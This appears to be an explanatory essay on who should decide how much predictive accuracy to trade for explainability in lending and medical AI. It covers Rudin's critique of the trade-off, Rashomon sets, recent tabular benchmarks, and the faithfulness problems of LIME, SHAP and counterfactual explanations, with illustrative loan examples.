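# Who should decide how much accuracy to give up for explainability in high-stakes AI

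## What accuracy and explainability mean, and who can choose between them

Banks, hospitals and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or a job. Some models fit on a single page, and anyone can check how they reach a decision. Others combine thousands or millions of numbers in ways that even their builders cannot follow, but sometimes predict better. An organisation that wants both the best predictions and a truthful account of each decision may have to give up some of one to get the other. Computer scientists call this the accuracy–interpretability trade-off, and they disagree about how often it arises.

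A lender with 10,000 loan applicants can use one of two models to assess them. One is a black box, a model whose workings nobody at the lender can follow, and it misjudges 1,500 applicants. The other is a scorecard, which adds up points for things like income and missed payments, and it misjudges 1,600. (All figures about this lender, here and later, are illustrative.) Choosing the scorecard lowers accuracy by one percentage point, or 100 people, but lets the lender show every applicant how the points added up. The 100 is a net figure, and the two models may disagree about many more people. If the scorecard is wrong about 400 applicants whom the black box gets right, and right about 300 whom the black box gets wrong, the choice of model changes the result for 700.

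### Accuracy

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a system's outputs match the true outcome, on a stated measure and a stated population. The population matters because a model scores higher when more of the cases are easy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe an example from fertility medicine in which including many obvious cases inflated a model's reported performance. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to pair any accuracy figure with test data that represent the expected conditions of use.

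The measure matters at least as much. The simplest one is the error rate, the share of people a model misjudges: 15% for the black box and 16% for the scorecard. It counts all mistakes alike, but a lender makes two kinds. It can refuse someone who would have repaid (a false positive, if default is the event the model is meant to detect) or approve someone who then defaults (a false negative). Suppose the errors divide like this:

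| | Black box | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants refused | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Defaulters approved | 500 | 400 |
| All errors | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Cost to the lender, if a default costs ten times as much as a lost customer | 6,000 | 5,200 |

The scorecard's mistakes cost the lender less than the other model's, so the lender gives up nothing by using it. Creditworthy applicants have reason to prefer the other model, because the scorecard turns away 200 more of them.

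The error rate also misleads when the event is rare. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants would default, a lender that approved everybody would misjudge 1,000 people, fewer than either model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, warn against judging medical models by the share of correct classifications, partly for this reason. The measures they recommend instead include AUC and calibration. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match what happens. For example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk should have the event.

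A model can do well on AUC and badly on calibration. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. In data on 894 women, it reached an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but would steer even the women at highest risk away from the more extensive operation.

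Doctors need a cut-off to act on such a probability, and choosing one involves a value judgement. The usual cut-off for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless major operations for each cancer caught. Clinicians in different countries consider cut-offs from 5% to 40% reasonable. At 10%, the model raised 164 false alarms and missed 20 cancers. When the researchers corrected its probabilities to fit the outcomes, it missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and its share of correct classifications fell. The corrected model was better for patients despite scoring lower on this measure, so anyone who compares a simple model with a complex one on this measure alone could pick the wrong one.

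### Explainability and the kinds of model

Explainability is the extent to which someone can tell a person, truthfully and usefully, why a system gave a particular output. An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow how it reaches each output. A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow, either because they are too complex or because the model's owner keeps them secret. Rudin and colleagues classify COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that has influenced bail and sentencing in the United States, as a black box because its workings are secret. When secrecy is the only obstacle, making the model public loses no accuracy, because publishing a scorecard does not change its predictions.

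Official bodies define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led there. NIST reverses the two definitions. US banking agencies define explainability as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, whereas the OECD's principles focus on whether the people affected can understand the outcome. If a rule required "explainability" without defining it, a bank could argue that a technical description of the mechanism was enough, and a refused applicant would still not know the reason.

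Most of the evidence on lending and medicine concerns five kinds of model:

- A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income exceeds a certain figure, that ends in a prediction.
- A scorecard assigns points to each fact about a person, and the total decides the outcome. Some are short enough for a doctor to memorise.
- An additive model also sums one contribution per fact, but each contribution can follow a curve: risk might fall steeply over the first years in a job and then level off. The credit scorecard is the special case in which the curve is a set of flat steps, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) explains.
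- A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.
- A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step between layers, and training sets the weights.

Trees, scorecards and additive models usually count as interpretable, and boosted ensembles and neural networks as black boxes, but a model's size also matters. A person can follow a tree two or three levels deep, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates, but not one with a thousand branches. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules. They treat explainability as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on the context and on who is asking.

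A developer can also keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output produced afterwards by a separate method. Researchers disagree about how truthful these explanations are. This matters because anyone who accepts them as good enough can keep the most accurate model instead of giving up accuracy for explainability.

### The accuracy cost

The accuracy cost is the extra error that comes with using the best available explainable model instead of the best model of any kind. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, gives it a formal basis. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models a developer could build, $\mathcal{H}_C$ the ones among them that are explainable enough, and $L(h)$ the error of a model $h$ on the chosen measure. Then

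$$\text{accuracy cost} = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_C} L(h) \; - \; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h)$$

For the lender this is 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. The true loss of accuracy can never be negative, because every explainable model also belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. It can be zero or close to zero, because many quite different models often reach almost the same error. If one of them is explainable, the lender can use it and lose almost no accuracy. Fazelpour calls it a mistake to assume beforehand that requiring interpretability must reduce accuracy.

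The result depends on which models are included in $\mathcal{H}_C$, and *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) notes that researchers have no accepted definition of interpretability for deciding this. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) proposes instead computing a curve that shows the best accuracy available at each level of interpretability. A lender could then see how much accuracy it would lose by using a tree with three tests or a scorecard with twenty lines.

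In practice, nobody knows either minimum in the formula. Developers compare the best explainable model with the best model of any kind that they have found, and both depend on how hard they have looked. If they spend another month on the scorecard and reduce its errors to 1,530, the measured accuracy gap falls from 100 errors to 30. If they spend that month on the black box instead and reduce its errors to 1,400, the gap doubles to 200. The measured gap can even be negative if a team tunes its scorecard more carefully than its neural network.

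Good simple models are hard to find because there are so many possible models to search. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that $p$ candidate facts about each applicant give $2^p$ possible selections of facts to use. Thirty facts give more than a billion selections, even before any points are assigned. Many standard training methods use shortcuts to search these selections and can miss the best model. Exact methods have become much faster. Vidal and Ferry report that the leading software for one large class of such problems runs between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. An old estimate of the accuracy lost by using a simple model may therefore be too high, although black boxes have also improved since then, which would make the loss larger.

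The choice also depends on how much labour is available. Rudin and colleagues say that people who build an interpretable model invariably discover faults in their data, which delays the launch but improves the result. They add that it can take several rounds with experts in the field to settle what "interpretable" should mean for the task. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that any account of the trade-off has to include the resources available. A small lender with one analyst may face a real conflict between accuracy and explainability that a larger team could have resolved.

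### Who can choose

The developer builds the system and puts it on the market. It selects the data and the kind of model, mostly determines how hard anyone searches for a simpler one, and controls what outsiders get to see. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". The term also covers an organisation that builds a system for its own use, so a bank that trains its own credit model is both provider and deployer. The article contains nearly seventy definitions, but it does not define accuracy, explainability or interpretability.

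Developers need technical explanations, such as which inputs drive a model's errors, and their needs have been met better than other groups'. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that most explanations went to engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and few reached end users. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, attributes this partly to engineers having little incentive to share what they learn about a model's faults.

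The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, such as a bank or a hospital. It decides whether to buy a system, where to set the cut-off, and whether staff may overrule the output. It can seldom change the inside of a model it has bought, and may not understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. A loan officer or a doctor needs an explanation that helps with the case at hand, especially in judging when to distrust the output. According to *TED* (2018), such people know their own field well and have little patience for complex explanations.

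Regulators normally limit which models others can choose, rather than choosing models themselves. They can rule out black boxes for some uses, require reasons for each decision, or make a developer justify a complex model against a challenger model, an alternative built to test whether the chosen one is warranted. To do this, they need documentation of the whole system that is detailed enough to check against the law. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that such formal documentation may conflict with the simplicity that end users want, so one document will rarely serve both groups.

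The person affected by an AI-assisted decision has the least choice. A loan applicant can go to another lender or contest a refusal, but has no say over which model the lender uses. This person needs a plain reason and something to act on. A counterfactual explanation can provide both by stating what would have had to be different in the person's data for the decision to change. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Someone who suspects discrimination needs more, because an explanation about their own income doesn't show how the system treats other people. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds that developers and deployers sometimes use a system's opacity to evade liability, and that an injured person's lawyer may be unable to make sense of raw audit data even after obtaining them.

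NIST remarks that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its extent without showing how to resolve it. The lender's choice involves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how much accuracy would be lost. This can be measured, but someone has to establish whether 100 people is the right figure, after a serious search and on a measure that fits the decision. The second is how much the explanation is worth. That depends on what people do with it because, as Fazelpour points out, interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as safety or fair procedure. A hundred extra mistakes may be worth accepting if applicants use their reasons to get errors corrected, but not if the reasons go unread. The third is who has the authority to decide. This would remain open even if everyone agreed on the first two answers, since the developer knows what else it could have built, the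 lender picks the model, and the applicants live with the refusals.

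## How much accuracy explainable models give up

### The claim and Rudin's attack on it

Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) was an influential early statement that accuracy and explainability conflict. Breiman was the statistician who invented the random forest, a black box that combines the votes of many decision trees. He wrote that the simple models people can understand usually predict less well than complex ones, and he called this conflict the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

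Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman that his large scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, retells the exchange and says Hoadley's result is the norm. She suspects that Breiman defined simplicity too narrowly. He compared complex models with straight-line formulas and with decision trees built using the shortcuts that 1984 computers could handle.

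DARPA, the US military's research agency, later drew the conflict as a chart in the announcement of its Explainable AI programme. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that neither axis has a scale. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as age, income or number of arrests. On such data, she says, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. How often this is true matters for policy, because she has proposed barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

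Her best-known example is COMPAS, the secret reoffending tool, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list $f$ that minimises

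$$\text{share of training cases misjudged by } f \; + \; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

The analyst chooses $\lambda$, the accuracy they will give up to make the list one rule shorter. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a lender with records of 10,000 past borrowers would add a rule only if it prevented at least 100 mistakes.

The example shows that courts gain little from COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box only because it is secret. Her case has stronger support from other studies she cites, in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

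Rudin also argues that interpretable models reveal faults in the data, and that the usual comparison leaves out the benefit of correcting them. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, whereas correcting such faults improved the predictions significantly. The formula for accuracy loss compares models on the same data, so it doesn't count gains from correcting the data.

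### The Rashomon set

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Rudin uses it to argue against his other claim. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest possible:

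$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{H}, \theta) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \le \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{L}(h') + \theta \,\}$$

Here $\hat{L}(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the training data. Suppose the lender's black box is the best possible model, with an error of 15%, and the lender accepts a margin of one percentage point. Every model with an error of up to 16% then belongs to the set, including the scorecard.

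Rudin expects the set of about equally accurate models to be large when outcomes are partly random. Two borrowers can have identical files, yet one loses a job and defaults. This randomness makes complicated models fit accidents in the training data and predict poorly for new people. Analysts then have to use simpler kinds of model, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

A large Rashomon set contains simple models if simple models can imitate complex ones. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, meaning that their predictions are nearly the same. Then a ball of radius $\delta$ around any complex model contains a simple model. If $N$ such balls fit into the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least $N$ simple models, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains. A larger set has room for more balls,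 which raises this minimum.

A developer can get a rough idea of the set's size without mapping it. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first, because similar scores make a large set more likely. They also fitted models of increasing complexity, such as deeper trees, to 52 public datasets. On all 52, added complexity reduced training error at first, then gained almost nothing while good models became a smaller share of all the possible ones.

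### Where the argument fails

If the inputs nearly determine the outcome, there may be few equally good models. If the simple models are too crude to approximate the complex ones, the set can be large and still contain no simple ones. "Simple" also has a mathematical meaning here. A polynomial of degree four is simpler than one of degree nine, but a loan applicant couldn't follow either. A model in the set can still be worse than the best one by as much as $\theta$, which for the lender could mean 100 more mistakes.

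Crook and colleagues object that Rudin gives no rigorous argument for two of her assumptions, that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. They add that a simple kind of model may have to grow too large to follow, and that a developer may not find a good simple model in a reasonable time even if one exists.

They also think that some fields contain hidden patterns, which are combinations of inputs too complex for any simple model to capture. Engineers spent decades designing features by hand for recognising images and processing language, until neural networks that learned their own features performed better. If a simple model could do as well, someone would probably have found it by now.

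The assumption that accurate simple models exist has more support for noisy tabular data than its critics allow. Semenova and colleagues prove that such models exist under stated conditions, and Rudin has since explained how noise produces large sets of models with similar accuracy. But those conditions can fail for any particular dataset. A developer can use the theory to judge whether a simple model is worth searching for, but still has to measure how much accuracy it loses.

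### Measurements on tables

Older studies often found no loss of accuracy. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes a comparison on nearly 100 datasets. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. Crook and colleagues also cite *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of public policy data by Bell and others (2022), to support their view that the reality is more complicated than a plain trade-off.

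Black boxes for tables have improved since then. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. Such a network reads a new table with its known outcomes and predicts the missing ones, without any further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared one of them, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of classification datasets. These are the average accuracies:

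| | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost, a boosted ensemble | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM, an additive model | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression, a straight-line model | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The additive model comes within a point of CatBoost's accuracy on three collections and falls two points behind on TALENT, so Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against a boosted ensemble. But the additive model trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, which would mean 140 to 510 more mistakes for 10,000 loan applicants. Logistic regression trails TabICLv2 by 5.9 to 10.8 points.

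Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems. These averages are evidence against her claim, but not conclusive, because they combine noisy datasets with ones whose outcomes are nearly certain. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited every training set to 1,600 rows. Foundation models do especially well on small and medium tables, so a bank with millions of records might find a different accuracy gap.

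How much accuracy a developer gives up also depends on finding the best interpretable model, which can be hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, using nine methods to predict amounts and seven to predict yes-or-no outcomes. It included no black boxes, so its results cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model instead. For amounts, EBM came first, and properties of a dataset, such as how closely it followed a straight line, helped to predict which methods would do well. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead, but most of the other methods were hard to separate, and no property of the data reliably predicted which would do best. Loan decisions and diagnoses are usually yes-or-no problems, so a developer who tries only one interpretable method may overstate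 how much accuracy has to be given up.

Their results also bear on Rudin's complaint about badly grown trees. Software that searches for the best small tree took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method. Its trees were much smaller, which made them easier to read, but they were also slightly less accurate, so better searching did not close the accuracy gap.

### How much the gap varies

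Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, report results for single datasets, which vary far more than the averages. Their measure is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, it combines the share of the model's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and then it averages the classes equally, however rare they are. Six of their seven datasets are shown here, with XGBoost, a boosted ensemble, as the black box:

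| | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (who earns a high income) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Churn (which customers leave) | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Spambase (which emails are spam) | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car (how acceptable a car is) | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Covertype (which trees grow on a plot) | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture (phases of a hand gesture) | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

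Logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost on Adult but scores only about half as high as XGBoost on Covertype. Most of that gap arises because logistic regression is linear, since a decision tree reaches 0.844 on the same data. The pattern is even stronger on the Car dataset. Treating logistic regression as representative of all explainable models would therefore overestimate how much accuracy they give up on such data. However, a tree this accurate may be too large to follow.

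Noise explains part of the pattern. The best accuracies that Elhadri and colleagues list for Covertype are above 97%, so the inputs nearly determine the outcome, and Rudin's theory allows for a large gap there. On Adult and Churn, no listed model gets much beyond 87%, and the gap between the tree and XGBoost is small. But low accuracy is a poor guide to whether a simple model will do, because on Gesture no listed model exceeds 67% and the simple models still fall furthest behind. Gesture's columns record hand movements, and a single reading means little by itself, so the data don't meet Rudin's other condition, that the columns be meaningful.

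### Networks with a readable last step

Some recent designs keep a neural network and make only its final step readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did this with TabICL, an earlier version of TabICLv2. Their model, KernelICL, predicts with a weighted average of known outcomes:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, y_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

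For a loan, $y_i$ is 1 if past borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 if not. The more closely the network's internal representation of that borrower matches its representation of the applicant, the larger the weight $w_i$. A predicted risk of 12% means that borrowers who defaulted account for 12% of the total weight.

On 55 datasets, KernelICL averaged 82.88% accuracy, against 83.05% for a single TabICL model and 83.33% for TabICL's usual setting, which averages many runs. The differences were not statistically significant, but a test that compares 14 methods on 55 datasets can easily miss a small difference. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested two versions of KernelICL against the newer TabICLv2, the better version trailed by 0.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the dataset collection.

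A person probably could not use these weights as an explanation. In the most accurate versions, they are spread over the equivalent of about 29% of the training rows, so a lender with 10,000 past borrowers would have to point to about 2,900 of them to explain one refusal. A list of only the five most similar borrowers is short enough to read, but using only those five lowers accuracy to 81.28%, almost 1.8 points below the single TabICL model. That loss is about ten times as large as the one in the headline comparison.

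Naming five similar people would not show why the network treats them as similar. On a diabetes dataset, though, the neighbours resembled each patient in blood glucose and body mass index, two well-known risk factors, so an expert could at least check whether the comparison was sensible. A loan officer might also learn something from five comparable files, but the applicant would not learn what to change, and the bank could hardly share other customers' records.

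Eisenberg and colleagues' own model gives something closer to an ordinary reason. For each case it produces a linear formula in which every fact adds to or subtracts from a score, and it stays within 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on every collection. But the model fits the formula to the network's predictions, on rows selected using the network's representation, so a fact with zero weight in the formula may still have affected which rows were used to fit it. On ten datasets, one formula shared by all cases was right 76% of the time, and adding a correction for each case raised this to 90%. Most of the improvement thus comes from a step that the explanation only partly covers.

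Elhadri and colleagues built XNNTab, a model that attaches short written rules to a neural network's internal features. On Covertype it scores 0.878, better than the decision tree, but an average decision uses 115 active features, compared with about three on the spam data. Explainable models for tabular data often give up almost no accuracy if designs like these count as explainable, but they can give up several points if an explanation has to be short and cover the whole calculation.

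### Images, text and language models

A table's columns usually mean something before any model is trained on them, but no single pixel in a photograph shows whether the photograph contains a chair. Crook and colleagues point out that people easily recognise objects and understand sentences but struggle to write down the features they rely on, which may be too numerous to list. Neural networks learn these features from data, in a form that is hard to put into words.

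Rudin agrees that very complex networks dominate in vision and language, and she attributes this to the lack of noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so there may be fewer equally good models to choose from. Her distinction depends on how noisy the outcome is, however, not on whether the input is an image. Five-year survival is a very noisy outcome, even when it is predicted from a scan. Many models may then perform equally well without any of them being a simple function of the pixels.

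Some forms of interpretability may not reduce accuracy even for images. Rudin and colleagues report that image networks built to reason from stored examples were as accurate as unconstrained ones. These are still deep networks, though, and the comparison with an example is easier to follow than the calculation behind it. How much accuracy interpretable models give up is much less certain for images than for tables, because the 2026 benchmarks described above cover only tables and Rudin's 2025 argument about images rests on theory.

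There is hardly any explainable model to compare with a general-purpose language model, since a scorecard, for example, cannot write a letter. Crook and colleagues suggest that language models became fluent as they grew because they learned subtle dependencies between words that are difficult to state simply. A comparison is possible when the task is narrow enough. For example, an employer that uses a language model to shortlist applicants could test it against a scorecard of qualifications and experience. Someone would first have to turn each CV into a row of facts, and any information lost at that stage would count towards the accuracy given up.

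### What the averages hide

A gap of a point or less can arise because researchers worked harder on one model than another. An earlier study found that IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, could outperform EBM. Billa and colleagues found that EBM was often better and attribute the conflicting results to the earlier study's settings, which had stopped EBM from combining facts. Rudin recalls that researchers used to show tiny improvements by preparing the data slightly differently for some methods or repeating experiments until they got the result they wanted.

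The choice of datasets can matter more than that. EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 points on BeyondArena and by 5.1 on TALENT, so a researcher who used only TALENT would report a gap more than three times as large as one who used only BeyondArena. A lender also has only one dataset, and the gap on it may be like the one on Adult or the one on Gesture.

An average can hide how badly a model does on a small group of people. Suppose 300 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and the scorecard misjudges 90 of them while the black box misjudges 45. The scorecard's error rate for that group is 30%, double the black box's 15%, but the 45 extra errors add less than half a percentage point to its overall error rate. A black box can also do well overall and badly for a minority. None of the averages above would reveal either case. Macro F1 gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones,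 but it gives no extra weight to a small group whose members have the same mix of outcomes as everyone else.

Most benchmarks also test a model on data that resemble its training data. In a second test, Billa and colleagues changed the mix of outcomes, for example by up to doubling the share of positive cases. When predicting amounts, EBM stayed among the best methods, while decision trees and polynomial formulas dropped in the ranking. The test included no black boxes, so it can't show whether they would have lost more accuracy. However, one neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines, so its accuracy could drop at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem beforehand.

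## Whether a black box can be explained afterwards

If software could accurately explain the black box's decisions after the fact, the lender could keep that model and avoid the scorecard's 100 extra mistakes. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. In their general form, they feed the model altered inputs and record how the output changes, without using the model's internal workings.

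### How the methods work

LIME replaces the black box with a simple formula that only has to hold near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps. The software makes many altered copies of an applicant's file and runs each one through the black box. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and then fits a straight-line formula that uses only a few of the inputs. In symbols, it looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

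$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 \; + \; \Omega(g)$$

where $f(z)$ is the black box's output for an altered copy $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the closer $z$ is to the applicant $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The weights in the formula are the explanation.

LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group, so the 94% accuracy was weak evidence of how well the classifier would do elsewhere.

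SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. It starts from a base value, the average output over a reference group, and adds the applicant's facts one at a time, noting how far each one moves the average. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the share of input $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S \cup \{i\}} - f_S\big]$$

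where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $f_S$ is the average output when only the inputs in $S$ are known.

Suppose a lender's model, Model A, uses only whether an applicant has missed a payment and whether they have started a new job in the past year. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have a new job, and the two facts are unrelated. Model A predicts a 70% risk of default for applicants with both problems and 30% for everyone else. The lender refuses anyone above 35%, and an applicant with both problems asks why they were refused.

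- The base value is the average over the four equally common kinds of applicant: (30 + 30 + 30 + 70) / 4 = 40%.
- If SHAP adds the missed payment first, the average rises to (30 + 70) / 2 = 50%, a gain of 10 points. Adding the new job then takes it to 70%, a gain of 20.
- If SHAP adds the new job first, that fact gets the 10 points and the missed payment gets the 20.
- Averaged over the two orders, each fact gets 15 points, and 40 + 15 + 15 = 70.

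The sum is correct, but the explanation hides how the model works. In model A neither problem raises the risk by itself. Model B, in which each problem adds risk separately, produces exactly the same explanation for this applicant:

| Predicted risk of default | Neither problem | Missed payment only | New job only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

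Under model A, the applicant would get the loan after fixing either problem, but under model B, fixing only one would leave the risk at 40%, and the lender would refuse again. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP's division is the only one of its kind that meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the credits add up to the model's output. The credit is therefore divided consistently, but the proof doesn't show that a list of credits describes the model. Extensions of SHAP give each interaction between inputs its own value, but thirty inputs have 435 pairs, and few applicants would read that many numbers.

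A counterfactual explanation, such as the higher income that would have got an applicant the loan, avoids dividing credit at all. To find one, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an altered file $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $y'$ is the output the applicant wants and $d$ measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The software raises $\lambda$ until the output for the altered file is close enough to $y'$. The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a crude measure, the search produced impossible earlier grades, such as an average of −1.6. A better measure left those grades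 unchanged and altered the exam score instead. The researchers also had to restrict race to the two values in the data, 0 and 1, because the search otherwise produced meaningless values such as 0.3. With both corrections, the method returned usable statements, such as that one Black student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

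That statement showed that the network's prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual in which race stays the same is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

### Unfaithful, unstable and contradictory explanations

Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation must reflect the process that produced the prediction. LIME can fail this test even when it works as designed. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no straight-line formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user, which helps only if whoever provides the explanation passes that figure on.

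People can also misread an explanation that is faithful to the model. According to *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), popular methods systematically give importance to inputs that are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose regular salary predicts repayment and one-off bonuses do not, but the lender's files record only total income and the bonus. A good model will subtract the bonus from the total to get the regular salary. An explanation may then list a large bonus as a reason for refusal, and an applicant would wrongly conclude that people with bonuses default more often.

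Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they met such disagreements in their daily work. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble to predict who earns a high income and used four methods to explain its prediction for one person. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the twelve inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth.

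The methods don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. But a refused applicant who asks for "the reason" can't tell which one the lender chose to measure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. The choice of method would then matter less, but the explanations wouldn't necessarily be true, since two methods can agree and both leave out an interaction.

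Explanations also differ between models that make almost the same predictions. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of cases. SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. A plausible-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

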